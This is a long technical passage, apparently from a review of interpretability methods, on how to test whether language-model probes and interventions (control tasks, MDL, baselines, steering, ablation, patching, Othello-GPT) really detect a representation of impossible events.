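Testing a probe on held-out sentences does not rule out a correlate that is present in both the training and test sentences. Suppose 50 of 100 sentences describe something impossible, and the subject is lifeless in 45 of those 50 but in only 5 of the others. A probe that detects only whether the subject is alive will classify 90% of these sentences correctly, and about 90% of new sentences written in the same way. It will also need few training examples, because language models represent the difference between living and lifeless things very clearly.

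Any of the following correlates could produce such a score. The last column gives sentences that would expose a probe relying on them.

| Correlate | Why it often goes with impossibility | A sentence that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Animacy | Many test sentences put a lifeless thing in a living role | "The nurse lifted the bridge" (impossible, living subject) |
| Concreteness | Inconceivable endings are often abstract nouns, like "sigh" | "The plan had a flaw" (possible, abstract nouns) |
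| Frequency | People seldom write about events that can't happen | "The falconer mislaid a sextant" (possible, rare words) |
| Imageability | Many impossible events are hard to picture | "The boy walked through the wall" (impossible, easy to picture) |
| Topic | Impossible statements may come mainly from philosophy | "Every square is a rectangle" (true, same topic as square circles) |

A direction can also mix several correlates, none of which would be enough alone. Lepori and colleagues' direction between improbable and impossible events may be such a mixture. Removing one correlate may then lower the score only a little, which could look like evidence that the direction represents impossibility itself.

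### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes do this when they predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 real ones and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cake" might always get the tag for a past-tense verb. Grammar offers no help with such tags, so a probe has to learn them word by word. The measure they propose is:

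selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on a control task with randomly assigned tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have learned almost any tags.

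Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Individual words are probably easier to recognize in the first layer, which helps a probe memorize their labels. Claims that impossibility "peaks" at a certain layer usually compare accuracy alone.

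Pimentel and colleagues object to selectivity because the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and they see no reason to penalize memorization when learning a language requires so much of it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier scored 74.48% on the control task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The activations identify the word, which helps with the control task too, so the control score doesn't depend only on the probe. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found that randomizing the labels and randomizing the activations are equivalent controls, so switching between them doesn't avoid the dispute.

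Impossibility is a property of whole sentences, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to such properties. Unlike words, most sentences appear only once. If each sentence gets its own random label, nothing the probe learns in training can help with held-out sentences, so the control score will always be about 50%. Selectivity is then just accuracy minus 50 points and adds no information beyond accuracy.

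Random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes two controls of this kind. Its probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One control gives all activations from the same position a single random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All fifty of the main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for impossibility would shuffle the labels among statements on the same topic.

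### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of sentences, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block of labels in full. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on. The total length is:

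L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | activations, probe trained on earlier blocks)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and K the number of possible labels. With thirty statements and two labels, sending every label in full takes 30 bits. Suppose a probe trained on the first 8 labels gives the right label a probability of 0.9 for each of the other 22. Each of these takes −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, so the total is 8 + 3.3 = 11.3 bits. If a second probe needs 20 labels to get this good, its total is 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the first found a much clearer pattern.

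Voita and Titov measured both accuracy and description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a flexible probe. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), which would suggest that ELMo encodes the random tags better. Description length was shorter for the real tags, as expected, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. At the next layer, accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, and the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits.

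Selectivity and description length expose memorization but not shortcuts. If every impossible sentence in the dataset had an inanimate subject, a probe could learn that pattern from a few examples, and the description would be very short.

### What the text alone predicts

A classifier trained only on the text makes it easier to detect shortcuts in the wording. Such classifiers often use TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that appear in few texts. The activations' contribution is the probe's gain over this baseline, and in several 2026 studies that gain is much smaller than you would expect from the probe's score.

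*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a description expresses. It was right 63.6% of the time, far above the 10% expected from guessing and the 10.6% of a probe trained on shuffled labels. But a TF-IDF classifier got 54.6%, and a probe on the model's initial word vectors came within 0.1 points of that. Only 9 of the 53.6 points above chance therefore depended on the model's later layers.

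A text's words are nearly enough to detect some properties. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF, which uses only word frequencies, reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 on detecting toxic text and attempts to get around a model's safety rules, both of which have a distinctive vocabulary. Activations helped more with judging whether a text was positive or negative, raising the AUC by 0.13. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for answers that flatter or agree with the user too readily beat TF-IDF by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 on a Llama model.

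The results depend on how strong a baseline researchers choose. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined everything they could measure without activations, including the text, the model's confidence and its consistency across repeated answers. They then measured:

gain = AUC(baseline + activations) − AUC(baseline)

The gain over the baseline was about 0.004 when models had to recall the codes of security weaknesses and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Probes on the activations alone did better on the recall task than on the multiple-choice questions, but so did the baseline. For a Qwen model, knowing only which code it had produced gave an AUC of 0.98, which left little room for improvement.

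*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares each probe with the strongest of four baselines built from the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty. In Qwen3-1.7B, the activations improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. The gains were larger for predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up when it didn't know the answer, at 7.4 points in Qwen and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B.

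Probes sometimes outperform strong baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict which abilities a query requires, using 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes got all three aspects right for 60% of the queries, compared with 36% to 39% for classifiers based on words, short phrases or sentence vectors. If the probes had relied on the same cues as those classifiers, they should have scored about as low.

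A text-only baseline can also be too strong. Kirin trained probes to predict from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning whether its answer would be right, and found an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in those tokens. Another language model, trained on the same task with only the 48 tokens as input, did about as well. The information was bound to be in the text, where a capable reader can find it, so this result doesn't show that the probe relied on superficial cues. A baseline is informative only if it is too simple to work out the property itself.

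For events like the cake in the freezer, word counts may be too weak a baseline, since a held-out item about a bridge made of soup shares hardly any words with the training items. A probe on the initial word vectors would be a fairer test, because those vectors reflect that soup is a food and "sigh" is abstract. Sentence probability adjusted for length and word frequency would also be fairer.

### Sentences that remove the shortcut

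It is better still to write sentences in which the shortcut can't work. In a role-balanced set, every word appears equally often in possible and impossible sentences:

| | in a hot oven | in a cold freezer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone baked a cake | possible | impossible |
| Someone froze a cake | impossible | possible |

Suppose a probe scores a sentence by adding one number for the verb and another for the container. The two impossible sentences together contain "baked", "froze", "oven" and "freezer", and so do the two possible ones. Both pairs therefore have the same total score, so no cut-off can put both impossible sentences above it and both possible ones below. Such a probe can classify at most three of the four sentences correctly. Getting all four right requires combining the verb with the container.

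"Baked" is still more closely related to "oven" than to "freezer", so the set also needs items in which the more closely related words describe the impossible event, such as a brake issuing a parking ticket.

Mathematics makes it easier to write exact pairs. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) pairs questions that differ only in a feature that a formal rule can check. Dividing a number by zero, taking the square root of a negative number within the real numbers, and inverting a matrix that has no inverse are all impossible, but each has a nearly identical counterpart with an answer. If only the impossible questions contained a zero, however, a probe could predict the label from that symbol alone. Including 0 ÷ 5 as well as 5 ÷ 0 would prevent that.

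Testing on a new kind of impossibility can then show whether the signal is general. The 2026 study of unanswerable questions limits its claims to formal impossibility and uses a separate collection only to test how far its direction transfers. Results on such tests can vary widely between models. When Kazei trained probes for correct answers on one set of questions and tested them on another, the Llama probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common answer, while the Qwen and Gemma probes lost most of theirs.

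Transfer rules out only the correlates that change between the two sets. A probe that detects strange descriptions would also transfer from frozen cakes to square circles. The evidence would be more convincing if a probe trained on violations involving heat could classify arithmetic in ordinary wording, labelling "Maria split 17 coins into two equal piles of whole coins" as impossible and "Maria split 18 coins into two equal piles of whole coins" as possible.

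### An audit of Lee's study

In the first version of Lee's study, the one coherent prompt on each topic was always the control, written as an ordinary contrast to the four noncoherent ones. If the controls were plainer, shorter or more everyday than the other prompts, a probe could have scored well by detecting those differences, without any information about coherence.

Grouped folds did rule out some explanations. A probe couldn't recognise a rewording of something it had seen in training, and topic was no help either. A probe that recognised only the topic would have to give all five prompts the same label. If it labelled a share q of the topics noncoherent, it would be right on a share q of the noncoherent prompts and 1 − q of the coherent ones, and its balanced accuracy would be:

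(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 0.50

The peak of 0.79 at layer 18 must come from something that differs within topics and recurs across them. That could be coherence or the style in which the controls are written. The folds can't separate the two because coherence and style are paired the same way in every fold. A true prompt such as "A plane figure is both a perfect square and a rectangle" would help separate them because it is coherent but written like a paradox.

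The small number of coherent prompts also makes the score imprecise. Each one changes balanced accuracy by 1/34, or about 0.03, so four more correct answers on coherent prompts would produce the gap between the model's own answers (0.67) and the best probe (0.79). Choosing the best layer also inflates the score. If a probe labelled all 85 prompts by coin toss, its balanced accuracy would average 0.50, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the best of 35 independent attempts would average about 0.64. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is probably smaller, and 0.79 is well above 0.64 in any case.

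Lee used a permutation test to check that the scores were not due to chance. It shuffles the labels many times, repeats the analysis on each shuffled set, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the real one:

P = (1 + number of shuffles that do at least as well) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 1,999 shuffles, P can't be lower than 1/2,000 = 0.0005. Lee tested 35 depths (34 layers and the point before the first), so the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests multiplies P by 35, which raises the minimum to 0.0175. The revised version reports a corrected P of 0.018 for its impossibility probe, which is this minimum, rounded. No shuffled set matched the real result, but we can't tell whether the true P is just below 0.0005 or far smaller.

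The result also reached significance by a narrow margin. If one shuffled set had done as well, the corrected P would have been 0.035, and with two it would have been 0.0525, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Running 99,999 shuffles would have lowered the smallest possible corrected P to 0.00035 and required only more computing time.

A tiny P would justify rejecting only the hypothesis that the activations are unrelated to the labels. A probe that detected control style would justify rejecting it just as strongly as one that detected coherence.

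The revised design is much better in this respect because the impossible statements have to differ from several other kinds of sentence, including improbable claims and semantic anomalies, as well as from a control. The best balanced accuracy for telling them from plain falsehoods is 0.97, which corresponds to one mistake in thirty statements. However, the impossible statements may still share similar wording. If most of them used "both" or "at the same time", a word-count classifier tested on the same folds would do nearly as well as the probe.

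### When a probe fails

A low score can only show that the probe, with the training it was given, couldn't extract the label at the chosen layer and token. It doesn't show that the model has no information about impossibility, because the activations nearly always allow an ideal reader to recover the sentence. Belinkov quotes several early probing papers that draw this kind of conclusion from low scores.

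Ritchie and colleagues describe a case in which classifiers trained on scans of macaque brains could not tell whose face the animal was seeing, even in some regions that respond to faces. Recordings from single cells showed that the same regions represent identity strongly. A linear probe can similarly miss information that a model represents. Suppose a sentence is impossible when exactly one of two activations is high, and possible when both are high or both are low. No weighted sum of the two activations can separate these cases, but a small network could easily.

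A probe can also fail a test because the test has too few sentences. With 26 pairs, a direction has to rank at least 18 correctly for the probability of doing that well by chance to fall below 5%. A direction that is right 60% of the time would fall short of 18 in about three out of four such tests. Kirin labels results like this "unresolved", which is more accurate than "no effect".

A negative result is more informative if the same probes succeed at a comparable task on the same sentences. If probes on several hundred role-balanced sentences always detect whether the last noun is a container, but never whether the event is possible, the model probably doesn't represent possibility at the full stop in a form that a single weighted sum can pick out. It might still reject the cake in the freezer when asked, by working out the answer in the tokens it writes afterwards.

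## Intervention experiments: testing whether a model uses what a probe finds

Researchers test whether a model uses what a probe finds by changing the model's activations while it processes a text and checking whether its output changes. The three main methods are steering, ablation and activation patching.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a direction to the activations. The researcher picks a layer, lets the model compute its activations there, adds the direction v multiplied by a chosen strength α, and lets the later layers continue from the changed values:

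h_new = h + αv

In the toy model with two activations, the oven sentence had activations of (0.4, 1.0) and the modal difference vector was (1.8, −0.75). Adding the vector with α = 1 gives steered activations of (2.2, 0.25). Their projection on the vector rises from about 0 to 3.8, which is above the freezer sentence's 3.2. If the model now answers that nobody could bake a cake in an oven, adding the vector is sufficient to produce that answer.

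Ablation removes a direction. The researcher shortens or lengthens v to a length of 1, written v̂, and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

h_new = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Removing the projection on the vector moves the freezer sentence from (2.0, 0.5) to about (0.47, 1.14). If the model then accepts that someone could bake a cake in a freezer, it needed that direction to reject the idea. Some researchers instead set the projection to its average over many sentences, because zero may be an unusual value.

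Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on the freezer sentence and stores the activations at, say, the full stop in layer 12. Then the researcher runs it on the oven sentence, replaces the activations at the same place with the stored ones, and lets the model finish. If the verdict changes to "impossible", something in the copied activations caused the change. The cause may not be a representation of impossibility, since the copied activations also include other information that distinguishes freezers from ovens. Copying only the part along a probe's direction reduces the number of possible causes.

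An ablation that doesn't change a model's output is hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that a model can have several routes to the same behaviour, so it may normally use the removed information and still produce the same output without it.

The result of an edit also depends on where it is made. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines how a model's answer to one question influences its answer to the next. In 19 models trained to follow instructions, ablating one direction at every position across a band of layers removed at least 85% of this influence. Ablating it only at the token of the first answer left between 16% and 88% of the influence, because later tokens already contained part of the information. An edit only at the full stop of the freezer sentence could fail for the same reason.

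### Decodable but inert, influential but hard to decode

The places where a probe succeeds can differ from the places where an edit matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared the two in a vision transformer, a model that splits an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, which I will call the summary token, gathers information from the patches, and the model's prediction comes from it. Huang and Chang trained the 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did perfectly.

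In one experiment, the researchers used an image with two shapes, A and B, and a copy without B. The model counted two shapes in the first image and one in the second. The researchers then took the activations of shape A's token from the two-shape image and patched them into the model's run on the one-shape image. Shape A is in both images, so if its token represented only A, the count should have stayed the same. In the middle layers, however, the patch changed the count from one to two, and the reverse patch changed it from two to one. Probes on these middle-layer tokens could not read the count accurately.

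In the final layers, probes read the count from the shapes' tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. Probes on the summary token also reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the count only in the final layers. Attention is probably still moving information from the shapes' tokens into the summary token in the middle layers, so an early edit to the summary token doesn't last. By the final layers, this transfer has likely finished, and the model no longer uses the information in the shapes' tokens.

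Huang and Chang saw the same pattern in 20 pairs of images. The middle-layer tokens carried some information, and a more flexible probe might have found more. The signal seems rough, since patching one token into an image with one shape never restored a count of three. Still, anyone who had chosen a layer by probe accuracy would have chosen one where the shapes' tokens no longer mattered. Lee and Lepori and colleagues looked for their best layers by how well they could read the labels, so we can't tell from their results where editing the impossibility signal would have the most effect.

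### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a probe's direction influence a model's answers. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". Their probe was the general truth direction of Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, which separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 even under this instruction.

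They then split the activations at layer 20 into the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by how closely each one lines up with the probe's direction, and again by how much a small change in it would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. That is more than the 0.02 expected by chance, but most of the features the probe weighted heavily were not the ones the answer was most sensitive to.

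Finally, they ablated sets of 16 features, counted how many answers changed, and measured how far each ablation moved the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and by how strongly they were active | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
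| Most influential in the sensitivity ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's output three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many of the model's answers. A feature can align with the probe's direction but rarely be active, and removing such a feature has little effect on the model.

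The paper's title makes the result sound more negative than it is. Ablating the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model does use something that lies along it. The set at the top of the table, which also came from information about the probe, recovered nearly all of this effect. The experiment is therefore evidence against inferring a model's mechanism from a probe's weights, but it doesn't show that what the probe found has no effect on the model's answers. Still, removing the direction left more than four fifths of the answers unchanged, even though it had separated true from false almost perfectly.

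When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features from the shared group and tested the model on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The ablation removed evidence for "True" and so tilted the model towards "False", rather than making it more honest or changing its answers at random. Ablating an impossibility signal might likewise tilt a model towards calling everything possible. These results all come from one layer of one model.

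### Moving a premise to see whether the conclusion follows

A signal for truth should also affect what a model infers. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this with school science questions. One question is whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The model processes premises such as "December is during the winter for New York", each stated to be correct, and then a proposed answer.

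The researchers found truth directions with several probing methods. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, they shifted the premises' activations along each direction, from true towards false, and measured where the proposed answer lay along the same direction. Answers that followed from the premises became less "true", by up to about ten percentage points, and answers that contradicted the premises became more "true".

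The strongest part of this evidence is that the two kinds of answer moved in opposite directions. If some of the added vector had leaked into the answer through attention, it would have pushed both kinds the same way.

But Schouten and colleagues measured the conclusion with the probe, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have answered differently. For probes trained without any premises, an unrelated or scrambled premise often shifted the score about as much as the relevant one did, though it should have made no difference. The direction has some influence on inference, but it also reflects a good deal that has nothing to do with logic.

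An equivalent test for impossibility might follow the premise "The oven has no power" with "Anna baked a cake in it." If an internal signal marks the second sentence as impossible because of the first, weakening the model's acceptance of the premise should also weaken that signal.

### Deleting a direction without deleting the information

Ablation can test necessity only if it removes the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) checked whether it does, using small models that tracked things such as the number of open brackets. After ablating a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the changed activations. In nearly every case, the new probe did as well as the old one.

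Jiang's explanation uses only two activations. Suppose a model writes the same yes-or-no value y into both, and the probe happens to read the first:

h = (y, y), and after ablation h_new = (0, y)

Suppose two activations both carry y, and a researcher removes it from the one the probe reads. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second activation. If the model's later layers read the first activation, performance collapses, and the researcher concludes that the model needed the information. If they read the second, nothing changes, and the researcher concludes that it didn't. Neither conclusion is justified, because the model still had the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports the same problem at one layer of the model it studied, where a label for truth was still fully decodable after the researchers had removed its direction.

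A more thorough method is to remove the first probe's direction, train another probe, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than chance. In one pretrained model that Jiang tested this way, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by 0.02%, which would usually count as evidence that the model did not use it, but removing the whole set of directions eliminated almost all of the model's performance. Across the two main pretrained models, removing the full set reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Probes also worked best several layers after the point where removal reduced accuracy the most. The method removes only information that a linear probe can find, so anything encoded in a more complicated form would remain.

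Random directions are an essential comparison, because any edit disturbs the model. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that damaged models so that their answers resembled the speech of people with different types of aphasia, a language disorder. Removing the direction for the matching type undid the damage in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction undid it almost as often, so the result is weak evidence that the damage works through the matching direction.

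In other cases the control supports the claim. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a direction for a behaviour called derailing. Across two halves of a test set, ablating this direction cut the number of derailed answers from 44 in 100 to 14, while ablating a random direction left 42. The two halves also produced similar directions, so the result didn't depend on a single sample.

### Steering towards impossible events

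Lepori and colleagues report the only published steering test of the modal difference vectors in an appendix and call it preliminary. They worried that the vectors might be by-products that don't affect the model's behaviour.

They wrote thirty sentence openings, such as "Someone fed the child with a", and tested two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each opening, they took the model's five most probable next tokens and extended each by four more tokens, choosing the most probable one each time. They did this without steering and again while adding one of three vectors, which point from probable events towards improbable, impossible or inconceivable ones. They added the vector at every token in a single layer, at five times its normal size because the results looked better than at three times.

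They scored each ending by its surprisal, or how unlikely it was under the unsteered model. In both models, average surprisal was lowest without steering, higher with the improbable vector, higher still with the impossible vector, and highest with the inconceivable vector. Hu and colleagues had found the same order for human-written sentences, and Lepori and colleagues take the match as a sign that steering had the desired effect.

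For three of the openings, these are the endings they print without steering and with the impossible and inconceivable vectors:

| Opening | No steering | Impossible vector | Inconceivable vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone fed the child with a (Gemma) | spoon, bottle of milk, knife, syringe, glass of water | new song, baby, song, video game, snake | smile, child, good thing, team, different kind of child |
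| Someone hit the ball with a (Llama) | bat, golf club, racquet, racket, stick | stick, real, boat, golf course, bow | hammer, bat, club, baseball, ball |
| Someone treated the wound using a (Llama) | topical antibiotic, solution of 0, technique, mixture of honey, tourniquet | 3, Japanese, bottle, French, real-life | number, series, few, smile, The |

Some of these endings are what the researchers hoped for, since nobody can feed a child with a video game. Others are not, because hitting a ball with a stick is ordinary, and so is every ending that the inconceivable vector produced for the ball. Several are fragments that describe no event, like "Japanese" and "3". For another opening, one of Gemma's endings was a string of stray symbols.

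Surprisal doesn't distinguish impossible endings from merely surprising ones, such as "Someone treated the wound using a Japanese". The scoring also makes success nearly automatic. The unsteered endings consist of the model's most probable tokens, and the same model then computes their surprisal, so they start close to the lowest possible score. Almost any edit that changes the model's output will raise the score and pass this part of the test, even if the edit has nothing to do with impossibility.

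The ordering of the three vectors is better evidence, since useless vectors wouldn't obviously produce it. But at the same multiplier, a longer vector changes the model's activations more. Probable sentences may well differ more from inconceivable sentences than from improbable ones, in which case the inconceivable vector would be the longest and disturb the model most.

The only baseline was the unsteered model. Random vectors of the same length would have shown how much surprisal comes from disturbance alone, and Lepori and colleagues did use random directions as a baseline in their main classification tests. Human raters could also have sorted the endings into the four modal categories. The test shows that strong steering along these vectors changes what small models write, and the printed examples suggest that the change is sometimes the intended one. It gives little evidence about whether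 the models use the vectors without steering, and none about whether a steered model would judge an event differently.

### Editing a board inside Othello-GPT

The clearest example of a probe leading to a successful causal test involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs elsewhere on the board.

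In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C4". The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so learning which moves were legal would help it predict the next one, but learning strategy would not. More than 99% of the moves it predicted were legal.

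The researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. These worked, but the model might still have been predicting moves in some other way. So they edited the board, as *Large language models learn to represent the world* explains:

1. Give the model a sequence of moves, and use the probes to read the current position.
2. Choose a slightly different position, for example with one disc changed from black to white.
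3. Adjust the activations in small steps until the probes read the new position.
4. Let the model continue, and see which moves it predicts.

The model predicted moves that were legal in the edited position, although the list of moves it had received still led to the original one.

This result is much harder to attribute to random damage than a rise in surprisal is. The rules specify exactly which moves become legal or illegal when one disc changes. Random damage to the activations would make the predictions worse, but it would almost never produce the right moves for a board that exists only in the edited activations.

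Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that a linear probe can read the board if its labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. No weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is can capture that pattern, so a linear probe for colour can fail even if the model represents the board accurately. A probe for impossibility might also fail because the researchers' categories aren't the ones the model uses.

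Editing a single layer has some effect, but editing several works better, according to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025). The model builds its representation of the board over many layers and uses it throughout, so a correction in one layer conflicts with information from the others.

The finding also holds in other models trained on Othello. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a model with one layer and one attention head encodes the board linearly, and that edits along the directions that encode it change the model's moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labels. The seven models had learned very similar features,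 which is evidence of what many architectures represent but not of what they use.

It is less clear that the result extends to ordinary language. Othello-GPT can hardly predict legal moves without tracking the board, whereas a language model can often predict the next word in a sentence about cakes and freezers from which words tend to appear together. The board also has only 64 squares with three possible states each. Lepori and colleagues note that language models have been fairly good at encoding the state of simple worlds but have struggled with more complex ones. Nobody has yet made an edit for impossibility whose effects are as exact as those of flipping a disc.

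### Edits that create their own effect

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that patching along a direction can change a model's output through a normally dormant pathway. In Jiang's summary of the objection, the output changes as if a feature had changed, although the model never relied on that feature.

Two activations are again enough to see how. Suppose A is 1 for impossible events and 0 for possible ones, but no later layer reads it. B is always 0 in ordinary text, but the later layers would respond to it if it ever changed. Now suppose a researcher patches along a direction that mixes A and B equally, (0.71, 0.71):

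- The freezer sentence has activations (1, 0), and its projection on the direction is 0.71.
- The oven sentence has activations (0, 0), and its projection is 0.
- Giving the oven sentence the freezer sentence's projection changes it to 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0.5, 0.5).

The patch sets B to 0.5, a value it never has in ordinary text. This changes the later layers' activations, and the model classifies the oven sentence as impossible. The patch took its information from A, but it affected the later layers through B, so the result doesn't show that the model normally uses A.

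Steering is especially prone to this problem because it adds a vector that may not match any natural activations. Lepori and colleagues multiplied their vectors by five, which probably pushed the models' activations far from those that ordinary sentences produce.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because even explanations that everyone would accept can meet it. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. Both sides can be partly right. The example above shows that the illusion is possible, but how often it happens in real models is an empirical question.

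Researchers can check for this problem by patching each part of the direction separately. In the example, patching A alone does nothing because no later layer uses it, and patching B alone does nothing because B is 0 in both sentences. A mixed direction that has an effect when neither part does alone is suspicious. Researchers can also copy the whole list of activations from a real sentence, so that every value at that position has occurred naturally, and see whether the smaller edit has a similar effect. Tiwari and colleagues also measured the side effects of removing their 16 shared features. The removal took away only 5.7% of the length of the activations, changed the model's overall predictions slightly, and left every reply a valid "True" or "False". Ablation is less likely than steering to produce values that the later layers have never received, but setting a direction to zero can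 still do so.

Barez and colleagues conclude that successful steering is evidence of causal influence but does not explain the mechanism. The Othello-GPT evidence goes further, because an unrelated pathway would be unlikely to produce the correct set of moves for every edited board.

### An experiment for impossibility

An experiment on impossibility can combine these lessons with a design by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They wanted to know whether models trained on both images and text use something visual when they reason about space in words. In Chameleon 7B, they ablated a direction that separates image tokens from text tokens. Accuracy on a task about following directions fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. They summarize such results with a difference:

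selectivity = change on the control task − change on the target task

Here that is 5.6 − (−27.6) = 33.2 points. None of 101 random directions had as large an effect. To test whether the effect depends on the size of the edit, they also tried directions that removed as much of the activations as the real one, and these did no selective damage. In two other models, a probe could read spatial information from the pathway for understanding images, but ablating it didn't selectively harm spatial reasoning, which depended instead on the pathway for generating images.

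For impossibility, the researcher would start with role-balanced sentences, in which people bake and freeze cakes in ovens and freezers, so that no single word gives the answer away. The next steps would be:

1. Train a probe for impossibility, remove its direction, and repeat until a new probe is no better than chance on held-out sentences.
2. Remove all of these directions together while the model answers questions, at every token from the end of the description onwards and across several layers.
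3. Train one more probe on the changed activations to confirm that the information has gone.
4. Repeat the experiment with the same number of random directions, and with random directions that remove an equal share of the activations.

The questions should include some that need a verdict about possibility and some that don't.

| Task | Example | If the model uses a signal for impossibility |
|---|---|---|
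| Judging an event | Could someone bake a cake in a freezer? | worse |
| Judging in context | The oven has no power. Could Anna bake a cake in it? | worse |
| Choosing a method | Would leaves or water make a better filling for a pillow? | worse |
| Ordinary facts | Is Paris the capital of Spain? | unchanged |
| Typicality | Do more people bake cakes in ovens or in airfryers? | unchanged |
| Grammar | Which is correct, "cold water" or "water cold"? | unchanged |

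Each task needs a few hundred questions. With 250, the standard error of an accuracy of 90% is about 2 points, so a drop of 3 points could be noise but a drop of 30 is clearly real. Suppose the edit lowers accuracy on judging events from 90% to 60% and on ordinary facts from 92% to 90%. The selectivity is the difference between the two drops, 30 − 2 = 28 points. If editing random directions gives a selectivity of about 1, the original edit changed something the model uses much more for judging possibility than for answering questions about facts.

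If the last probe still works, the experiment can't show whether the information is necessary, regardless of how much the answers changed. If every task gets worse, including grammar, the edit has probably just damaged the model.

If performance dropped on questions about both possibility and facts but not on grammar, that would suggest that the model relies on a general signal for falsehood or for things being wrong. If performance on typicality also dropped, the signal might be closer to how likely an event is. Separating impossibility from strangeness would take another set of questions about impossible events described in ordinary words, such as splitting 17 coins into two equal piles of whole coins.

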